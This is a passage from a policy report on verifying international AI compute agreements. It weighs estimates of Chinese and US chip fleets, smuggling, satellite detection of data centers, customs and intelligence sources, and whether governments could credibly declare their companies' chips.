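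A die is also useless for AI until someone packages it with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside it. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have made about 1.2 million to 1.5 million Ascends in 2025 if it had enough memory (their figures are not fully consistent). For 2026, they expected Chinese factories to supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, although there would be enough dies for more than five million. An outsider who knew SMIC's exact output could therefore still be wrong about the number of finished chips by more than a factor of ten.

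Outsiders can check estimates of Huawei's total chip output against its memory supply, because most of that memory came from abroad. Patel and colleagues count 13 million memory stacks that reached China, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung alone shipped seven million of those stacks in the month after the US announced controls in December 2024 and before it enforced them. Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 chips is about twice what the forecast supply of Chinese memory would have allowed, so Huawei could reach it only with leftover or smuggled foreign stacks, or if Chinese memory production beat the forecast. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

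Epoch AI's range for 2025 is narrow mostly because it trusts SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers more detailed than the alternatives. Bernstein counts only 13% fewer chips, but fewer of them are the powerful 910C. At Epoch AI's own conversion rates, Bernstein's total comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's range of 450,000 to 620,000. The conversion rate is also doubtful. Epoch AI counts a 910C as roughly 0.77 of an H100 based on its specifications, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using that figure would by itself lower the 2025 total to about 430,000. Epoch AI's range, whose width is 32% of its central count, is therefore too narrow. The gap between the lowest and highest published totals is 76% of that count, which better reflects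 outsiders' uncertainty.

### How teardowns found TSMC's dies

Analysts learned about the TSMC dies partly through teardowns, in which engineers open a chip's package and examine the silicon under a microscope. The size and layout of the die identify the design, and the dimensions of its transistors and wiring show which factory's process made it. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC, which said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

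A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, along with memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had identified in 2024, not a newer one, which fits the account of a stockpile.

Teardowns provide unusually solid evidence about Huawei because they don't rely on anyone's claims, but they establish only where the sampled chips came from. A few samples can't show whether Huawei had 300,000 TSMC dies or three million, so the figure of 2.9 million has to come from other evidence about TSMC's orders and deliveries. The discovery of TSMC dies still changed how analysts should read any estimate of Ascend output, because chips that Huawei finished in 2025 could contain dies made in an earlier year and another country.

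### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because everyone who handles them outside China has a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, about twice as wide as the estimate itself. The figure combines two estimates of the same flow, one from each end of the smuggling route.

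At the export end, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the trade, but possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

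Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers seem to hold far fewer chips than it imported. The detection rate is even weaker evidence, because Epoch AI based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

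At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After it allowed for buyers who bypass the dealers, its median estimate through 2025 was 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but they draw on some of the same cases. The dealer method also follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that estimated 20,000 to 800,000 chips for 2024.

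Trade records offer a more independent check on smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, and customs statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but the gap makes the low end of the smuggling range easier to believe than a figure near zero.

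### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up everything Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. The newsletter's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It has four parts:

- 460,000 from legal purchases abroad (395,000 to 570,000)
- 452,000 from smuggling (193,500 to 1.345 million)
- 904,000 from Chinese designers (560,000 to 1.1 million)
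- 1.026 million rented from data centers abroad (600,000 to 1.8 million)

ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models would need, and got nearly the same total. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers its number unlikely to be accurate far beyond the right order of magnitude. New evidence can shift such estimates substantially, as when the Supermicro indictment alone raised its median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

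Rented chips are the largest part of the estimate and contribute most to the width of its range. ChinaTalk had to assume sizes for clusters in Southeast Asia and apply a multiplier for those it hadn't found. It asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. So part of the uncertainty about how much computing power China can use comes from American companies' secrecy.

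In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the five largest US hyperscalers owned over 70%, including about 25% for Google. The estimate for China excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei products, so it also omits chips from smaller Chinese designers, which ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The world total is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's 5% is a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would raise China's share to about 9%, or between 7% and 14% across that estimate's range.

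Outside estimates barely cover Alibaba. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head unit has sold 470,000 chips, which amount to only 70,500 H100-equivalents because each chip is weak. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, so it gives no range for Alibaba's fleet to compare with the one for Google's TPUs.

The Chinese government publishes some totals. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's first three categories. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals half as many H100s. The official total is of limited use for an agreement because it doesn't specify which type of operation was counted.

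### The error ranges compared

Quantities are in H100-equivalents, except for Trainium2, which is counted in chips. The first Trainium2 range is described as plausible in its source, and the others are 90% ranges.

| What the estimate covers | Central value | Range | Width as share of central value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's fleet, end of 2025 | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 6% | Epoch AI |
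| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million | About 36% | Epoch AI |
| Amazon's Trainium2, first estimate | 2.5 million | 2–3 million | 40% (Amazon later said 1.4 million) | You and colleagues |
| Amazon's Trainium2, reworked estimate | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million | 74% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Ascend output, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 | 61% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Ascend output, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 | 32% | Epoch AI |
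| China's legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 38% | ChinaTalk |
| All chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 60% | ChinaTalk |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | About 200% | Epoch AI |
| Chips China rents abroad | 1.026 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 117% | ChinaTalk |
| Everything China can use | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 107% | ChinaTalk |

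### How well the first two premises hold up

The argument that transparency is unequal assumes that outsiders can estimate US fleets from public records. They can do this for Nvidia's total sales and CoreWeave's fleet, and roughly for Google's fleet if Epoch AI's range accurately reflects the uncertainty. They could not do it for Amazon's fleet until Amazon announced a number. Securities rules required the companies to report dollar figures, but only voluntary statements by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Amazon showed how far off outsiders' chip counts were.

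Outsiders can count Chinese fleets better than the second premise implies. Analysts can estimate China's legal chip imports about as accurately as Google's TPUs. Their estimates of Huawei's output are less accurate, but most of the disagreement among Ascend figures disappears when the figures measure the same thing. The main difference is that no one has been able to test the Huawei estimates. Epoch AI's error about Amazon's Trainium2 lasted only until the company's next earnings report, but a similar error about Huawei's 910C could last for years.

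The premise that China's chips are harder to count does hold for smuggled and rented chips, where the range of each estimate is wider than its central value. Together these chips may account for half of the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

Percentage errors make the American side look easier to monitor than it is. The range of estimates for Google's TPUs spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips in the 5% share Epoch AI attributes to China. If the two countries agreed to cut their fleets by the same proportion, the percentage error would matter most, and China would be harder to check. If they instead capped both fleets at the same number of chips, the absolute error would matter, and Chinese officials could fairly object that a hidden fraction of one American company's chips might exceed everything Huawei has made.

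The largest uncertainty about China's chip count is the million or so H100-equivalents that its companies rent abroad. It is also the uncertainty Beijing controls least, because the records belong to cloud companies in the United States, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The US government could require at least the American companies to hand over their records without China's cooperation.

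## What can each government detect without the other's cooperation?

Governments have sources that the analysts who publish chip estimates lack, including spies, licence records and better satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of checking an AI agreement by whose cooperation they need. National technical means need no one's cooperation. Access-dependent methods, such as data center inspections, need the consent of the country under suspicion. Hardware-dependent methods, such as chips that report their own location, need rules that bind chip manufacturers.

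One list of national technical means includes remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It has no separate entry for signals intelligence (intercepting communications and breaking into computers), but that belongs in the same category. Some of these methods reveal a building or the power it draws, others reveal the chips inside, and a few might reveal what the chips are computing.

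### Satellite and thermal images

From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except for three features that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling is the most informative because chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooler, counts the units, measures the fans, and looks up how much heat such equipment normally removes. It then calculates the site's IT power, which is the electricity that goes to the computers:

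IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates are usually less precise. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying coolers can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

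The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia through a series of satellite images. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so spinning fan blades leave coloured smears, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that a building is running. It also looks for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from a few cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't judge it operational until May 2026. Counting finished buildings would therefore have dated Huawei's working chips there more than a year too early.

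A running building may also be partly empty. The campus has four buildings with dense cooling, which could support 286 megawatts according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of Epoch AI's research. Epoch AI projects only 216 megawatts because it assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. That is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone, and satellites can't check it. Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings now running hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, but they would hold about 107,000 if their racks were full.

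Infrared images help show whether a site is running. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from a large group of chips is hard to mask. Epoch AI has sometimes used thermal images from drones, which a foreign government could not openly fly over Inner Mongolia. Infrared cameras on satellites generally produce coarser images than visible-light cameras do. Even a perfect thermal image would show only how much heat leaves the building, which doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

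Some data centers are hard to assess from above even when nobody is trying to hide them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. A government that wanted to conceal a site would have more options. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could include promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites, as the START nuclear treaties did.

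### The electricity behind 100,000 H100-equivalents

An observer can convert a site's power into computing capacity only by knowing which chips it holds. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company earlier known as xAI. It has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and uses 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore has 18 times as much computing capacity on about seven times as much electricity. Scaled to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the figures are:

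Nvidia chips at Colossus 2: 1,246 MW ÷ 14.75 ≈ 84 MW

Ascend chips at Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 0.81 ≈ 210 MW

Actual H100s, which are older and less efficient than the newest Nvidia chips, fall between the two. Each is rated at 700 watts. When Epoch AI lacks better data, it multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and nearby equipment, which gives about 122 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Cooling and other overheads add another 20% to 50% in every case.

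For comparison, an aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts around the clock, because each tonne takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity to produce.

| Site | IT power | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, newest Nvidia chips | 84 MW | 101–127 MW |
| 100,000 actual H100s | 122 MW | 146–183 MW |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, Ascend 910 series | 210 MW | 252–315 MW |
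| Aluminium smelter, 500,000 tonnes a year | Not applicable | About 800 MW |

The Ascend site would use about a third as much electricity as the smelter, and the newest Nvidia chips about a seventh. China produces more than 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes over 60 gigawatts, so a single large AI cluster would barely register in national or even provincial electricity statistics. But a smelter and a data center look very different from above, so an analyst who combines power data with images can tell them apart.

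Epoch AI estimated Horinger's 210 megawatts mainly from its cooling equipment. It then used the chips' known efficiency to estimate the number of chips, so an error in the assumed efficiency would also make the chip count wrong. However, the ratio of about 2.5 between Ascend and Nvidia matches what Xataka reports from SemiAnalysis about the newest Nvidia chips.

Huawei's Ascend chips are inefficient, so Chinese sites that use them need bigger substations and more coolers for the same computing capacity, which makes them easier to find. But the inefficiency also makes it harder to infer a site's capacity from its power use. A Chinese site with 210 megawatts of IT power could hold Ascends equivalent to 100,000 H100s, or the newest Nvidia chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s if Huawei's competitors had smuggled in that many. This uncertainty is larger than the usual error in estimating power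 from the coolers.

Spies or sensors on the grid could give a better figure for a site's power use than a count of its fans. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use would allow a rough estimate of its total computation, but they warn that such coarse measurements may only catch large violations. In a loose precedent from economics, researchers have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to look for exaggeration.

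### A fleet split among many sites

A government could also divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need 10.5 megawatts of IT power with Ascend chips, or 4.2 megawatts with the newest Nvidia chips. Many factories and ordinary data centers use that much. Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power.

False alarms would make the search harder. Suppose a country has 500 industrial sites as large as the single Ascend cluster and 50,000 as large as one of its 20 fragments. If analysts wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated sites, they have to investigate five false alarms when looking for the single cluster and 500 when looking for the fragments. They might flag all 20 fragments and still not know which of the 520 flagged sites they are. These numbers are invented, but small sites are far more common than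 large ones in any industrial economy.

The usefulness of splitting chips across many sites depends on the agreement. To train one model across 20 sites, a company has to move large amounts of data between them, which can slow training. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that this slowdown will be minimal. It calls the assumption pessimistic and makes it so that its proposals will work even in bad conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also raises the concern that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. If an agreement capped the total number of chips, the sites could exceed the cap without being connected.

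Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain, since they may not be able to find secret data centers. That seems right if a government disperses its chips from the start. But dispersal also makes leaks more likely, because 20 sites need more managers, technicians and contractors than one.

### Customs, supply chains and payments

Governments can use customs records to track the chips themselves. Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data center, usually leaving an export record in one country and an import record in another. Epoch AI combined customs data with estimates of domestic production and found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If China declared its data centers, the US government could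 compare the chips they need with the chips China imports. Wasil and colleagues would treat a surge of imports far beyond that need as a sign of a violation.

This works less well when a chip's first recorded destination is not its last. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and found "a consistent pattern of chip movement". It thinks its figures almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and trade data. It also cites press reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Customs data can show that those chips reached Southeast Asia, but not whether they stayed there.

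The United States can ask other governments to help fill this gap. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia said it would tighten its rules. Such help doesn't require China's consent, but it does need the agreement of Malaysian officials, who have to balance US pressure against the money that data centers bring in.

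Payment records could also reveal chip purchases. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. They cite a bank's report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A payment record can identify the buyer and the price, but the buyer may be a shell company. And when a Chinese company pays Huawei in yuan through a Chinese bank, American investigators can obtain very few records of the payment.

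Analysts can also use supply figures to test claims about data centers. Tom's Hardware reported on a 1-gigawatt data center that the Chinese developer Z.ai was said to have built with only Chinese chips, at an undisclosed location. Horinger has roughly 113,000 Ascend chips on 170 megawatts, according to figures from Xataka and Epoch AI. At that ratio, 1 gigawatt would take about 665,000 Ascends, while Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in all of the previous year. The site is therefore probably partly empty or uses chips from several manufacturers. Tom's Hardware notes that China can put up a 1-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

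All these methods become weaker as China makes more of its own chips. Much of the silicon and memory in the Ascend 910Cs at Horinger probably came from Taiwan and South Korea, whose manufacturers have shipping records. Epoch AI expects another building, now under construction at Horinger, to open in February 2028 with capacity for 100,000 Ascend 950s, which depend much more on SMIC's factories. The United States and its allies could still track the foreign machines SMIC buys and estimate how much it can produce, but they would have no record of individual chips.

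### Human sources and signals intelligence

People who work inside a project could reveal more than any of these records. An engineer may know how many chips a site has, who uses them and what model they are training. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, since they have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claims. To show how large whistleblower rewards can be, Wasil and colleagues cite the $83 million that the US securities regulator awarded to three whistleblowers in a case against the bank Merrill Lynch.

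That precedent comes from a country whose law protects whistleblowers. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden data center to Washington would risk prosecution for espionage, and China broadened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had broken up a network of CIA informants between 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen of them. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a government could stop employees from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but holding them inside China would require Beijing's permission.

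China has better opportunities to recruit people in the United States, where AI companies employ large international workforces and engineers often change jobs. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the company's TPUs and data centers, while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case concerned trade secrets, but someone with that kind of access could also supply a chip count.

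Signals intelligence might reveal the most, because companies keep their chip inventories and training schedules on computers. Both governments have broken into relevant systems before. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had hacked servers at Huawei's headquarters. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls on chips.

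But these are the successes and failures that became public, and outsiders can't tell how much access either side has now. Access can also end suddenly when the target replaces a system or discovers the intrusion. A government may also be reluctant to use what it learns, because accusing the other side of a breach could expose the source. Its intelligence agency might therefore be confident about a hidden cluster long before the government can say so publicly.

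### How much the public surveys cover

The main open-source survey of AI data centers covers the United States far better than China. It began with 13 sites, all American. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The Build-out*, Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data, shows only three of the 86 in China. Globaia attributes this to what people can verify from open sources and warns against treating it as a map of where computing power is.

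Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch AI's data, but they treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about its projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States has most of the computing power in AI supercomputers, followed by China. Undercounting China probably doesn't change that order, but it makes the estimated size of the gap unreliable.

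Horinger may be Huawei's largest data center in China, according to Xataka, yet its 81,000 H100-equivalents are less than 5% of the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country. The rest must be spread over many other sites, most of which the survey doesn't include.

The survey's coverage of the United States also has large gaps. By November, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of global AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The United States has about 72% of the global total, so on these central estimates the survey located at most 62% of American capacity, even if every chip it covered was there. No one has published a nearly complete map of either country. But the missing share doesn't measure how well American companies could hide chips, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

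Private firms and governments may have better maps. SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that relies on satellite images and isn't publicly available, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. ChinaTalk produced its own rough total for China and hoped that the US government secretly had a credible one. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's 2025 production is disputed, so it doesn't prove that the government has a credible total.

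### What China can learn that the United States can't

China's main advantage is that US data centers leave a trail of public records. In the United States, a data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often includes blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name, and local governments tend to put these documents online. Grid operators announce large new customers, and developers seeking tax breaks sign agreements that become public. Local and national newspapers also report on the projects. A New York Times article alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi.

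Analysts can use these sources to check one estimate against another. For the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six independent figures for the power of each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. A Chinese analyst could do the same from Beijing. For Horinger, the estimate of 286 megawatts from the cooling equipment could be checked only against the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures are fairly close, but they all describe the site's electrical and cooling equipment, and no permit or company statement confirms how much of it Huawei uses.

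Permits also reveal plans before construction starts, which is valuable for an agreement that limits future growth. Without permits, satellite imagery reveals a project only once builders clear the land. At Horinger, they did so in October 2023, about 20 months before the first building was running.

American documents still leave out a lot. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data center, because AI developers rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon under secret terms. Permits show how much power a site can use, but not how many chips it has. Classified facilities don't appear in the usual databases. Chinese intelligence would have to fill these gaps by other means, and it has no equivalent of the export licences that let Washington follow Nvidia's sales to China.

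Foreign readers can also learn some things from Chinese public notices. In September 2026, a local government announced that another Horinger building had passed its completion filing, and Epoch AI used the notice to project an opening date. Chinese officials like to publicise investment, and their announcements give American analysts dates and building names they would otherwise have to guess. But officials who post such notices by choice can stop, whereas an American company that wants generators usually needs the permit.

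The United States has a stronger position in the supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes most of their fast memory, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. All three cooperate with Washington to some degree. This helps the US government estimate China's total capacity better than China can estimate America's, but it helps much less with locating China's chips. A cap on total chips would make better use of that advantage than a rule about individual data centers, at least until China's domestic production replaces most of its imports.

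### The odds of finding a secret project

Because every method can fail, Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several so that one covers another's weaknesses. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of their five national technical means has a 30% chance of exposing a secret project within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the project uses domestic chips and pays for them through domestic banks, customs data and financial intelligence may be useless, which would leave three methods and a 66% chance of detection. If all five methods succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%.

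The 30% is made up for illustration, and real figures would vary with the size of the project, but the example suggests treating any single estimate of the chance of detection with some caution. An estimate based on past discoveries is also likely to overstate the chance of detecting projects that a government deliberately hides, because the public surveys have mostly found companies that were building in the open.

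Finding a cluster is also easier than knowing what it does. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellites and intelligence operations can help a state understand the "broad shape" of another's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. They don't think a state can reliably learn the details of another's computations this way, so they consider unilateral methods of limited use for checking rules about how companies train or run AI models. A spy or a hacked server could reveal those details, but an agreement can't rely on either being in the right place.

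With the same assumptions as in the earlier training-run example, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days if Huawei linked the three running buildings. The US government can work this out from satellite images, a few public notices and what it knows about Ascend chips. It can also see from the fans that the buildings are operating, but not whether Huawei is training a model or renting out the chips to run existing ones. Scher and Thiergart think that even a verifier with power measurements would struggle to tell these uses apart if the operator were trying to deceive it.

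## Can a government credibly declare the chips its companies hold?

Neither government can fully count the other's chips from outside, so most agreements on computing would start from what each side declares. A government can make a credible declaration only if it knows what its companies hold, has the legal power to tell a foreign government, and can give that government reason to believe it. China's government probably knows more about its companies' chips and has more legal power to disclose that information, but a US declaration would probably be easier to believe.

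### What Beijing knows

Chinese officials have several ways to collect chip numbers. Data center operators need a telecommunications licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a construction project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year generally needs an energy review. That is an average of only 570 kilowatts, enough for fewer than 300 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus. State-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so they meter the sites the reviews cover. The review rules make an exception for projects that involve state secrets.

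Officials also review purchases of foreign chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that companies wanting Nvidia's H200 would probably have to explain to regulators why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Regulators who run such a process learn which companies want foreign chips and how many they want.

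But this paperwork doesn't necessarily give Beijing an accurate total. Chinese state media reported in August 2025 that ten of the country's 31 provincial-level regions had connected their monitoring systems to a national computing platform. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the main planning agency was conducting a nationwide assessment of data centers after a building boom left many of them underused. The agency would have had less need for this assessment if it already had a reliable register.

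Local officials also have a history of giving Beijing false figures. In January 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is, admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it reported for 2016 did not exist. Officials there wanted to look successful, and a region that competes for data center investment has a similar reason to count chips that haven't arrived.

Chinese companies may also hide chips from their own government. Chinese regulators discourage purchases from Nvidia, so a company that bought smuggled Nvidia chips has reason to keep them out of Chinese records as well as American ones. Beijing could therefore send Washington an incomplete declaration in good faith. It could correct this by offering companies an amnesty and punishing those that still lied, but a reliable count would probably take months.

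### What Washington knows

The US government does not routinely count the AI chips in the country, though it has strong powers to do so. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry to support national defense, lets the President require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect company records and premises. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, uses this power to survey industries.

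In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing large AI models or planning to. President Biden's executive order on AI had told the department to find out who had large computing clusters, where they were and how powerful they were. Major AI developers and compute providers had answered by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS then proposed making the reports quarterly in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

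Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations and any new cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent follow-up questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer and 14 days to fix an incomplete response. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that complying would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, a trivial burden for companies that spend billions on chips.

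These reports would have suited an agreement to give notice of large training runs, but would not have supported a cap on total chips. The cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or half that if one counts 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. A company with 20 unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s each would own 800,000 chips but have no cluster to report. The proposal covered American companies' foreign branches but did not clearly cover subsidiaries they incorporate abroad.

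BIS never finished the rule, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it. The power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act, so the administration could order a new survey without reviving the proposal.

The survey power is temporary. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the survey power among the few permanent sections. As of August 2026, most of the Act was due to lapse on September 30, and a pending bill would have extended it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the administration was still relying on the Act in October to raise fuel production, which suggests that Congress extended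 it. An agreement meant to last ten years would need a more durable basis.

US companies can also fight surveys in court, though a Chinese company would have little hope of stopping a government survey this way. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, a judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency soon agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received. BIS's proposal was less vulnerable to a procedural challenge, because BIS invited comments and planned to use an existing approval for its industry surveys.

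The US government may soon have better records of some American companies' chips abroad than of their chips at home. BIS now requires monthly reports on advanced chips that suppliers send without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report lists the product, its computing power, the quantity, the date, the companies involved and the final destination. Similar reports for every large delivery inside the United States would provide much of the data needed for a national count.

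### Whether the law allows disclosure

According to the Federal Register, the Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing or disclosing confidential answers that companies give in such surveys unless the President determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national defense". The President could release the data without asking Congress, but he would have to find that national defense requires giving Beijing companies' confidential figures. An official who disclosed the data without this authority could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

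Companies could also demand compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay when it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A national total would reveal little about any single company, so it would carry less legal risk than a list of chip counts by site. But inspectors can't check a national total by visiting one building, and the details that would make a declaration more useful to them would also reveal more commercial information.

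Congress could remove most of these obstacles with a law that required the reports and specified who could see them, as it did in 1998 for chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The survey power would be an awkward substitute, because it exists for studies of industry's ability to support US defense. The government could argue that monitoring an arms agreement serves the same purpose, but companies would have grounds to object.

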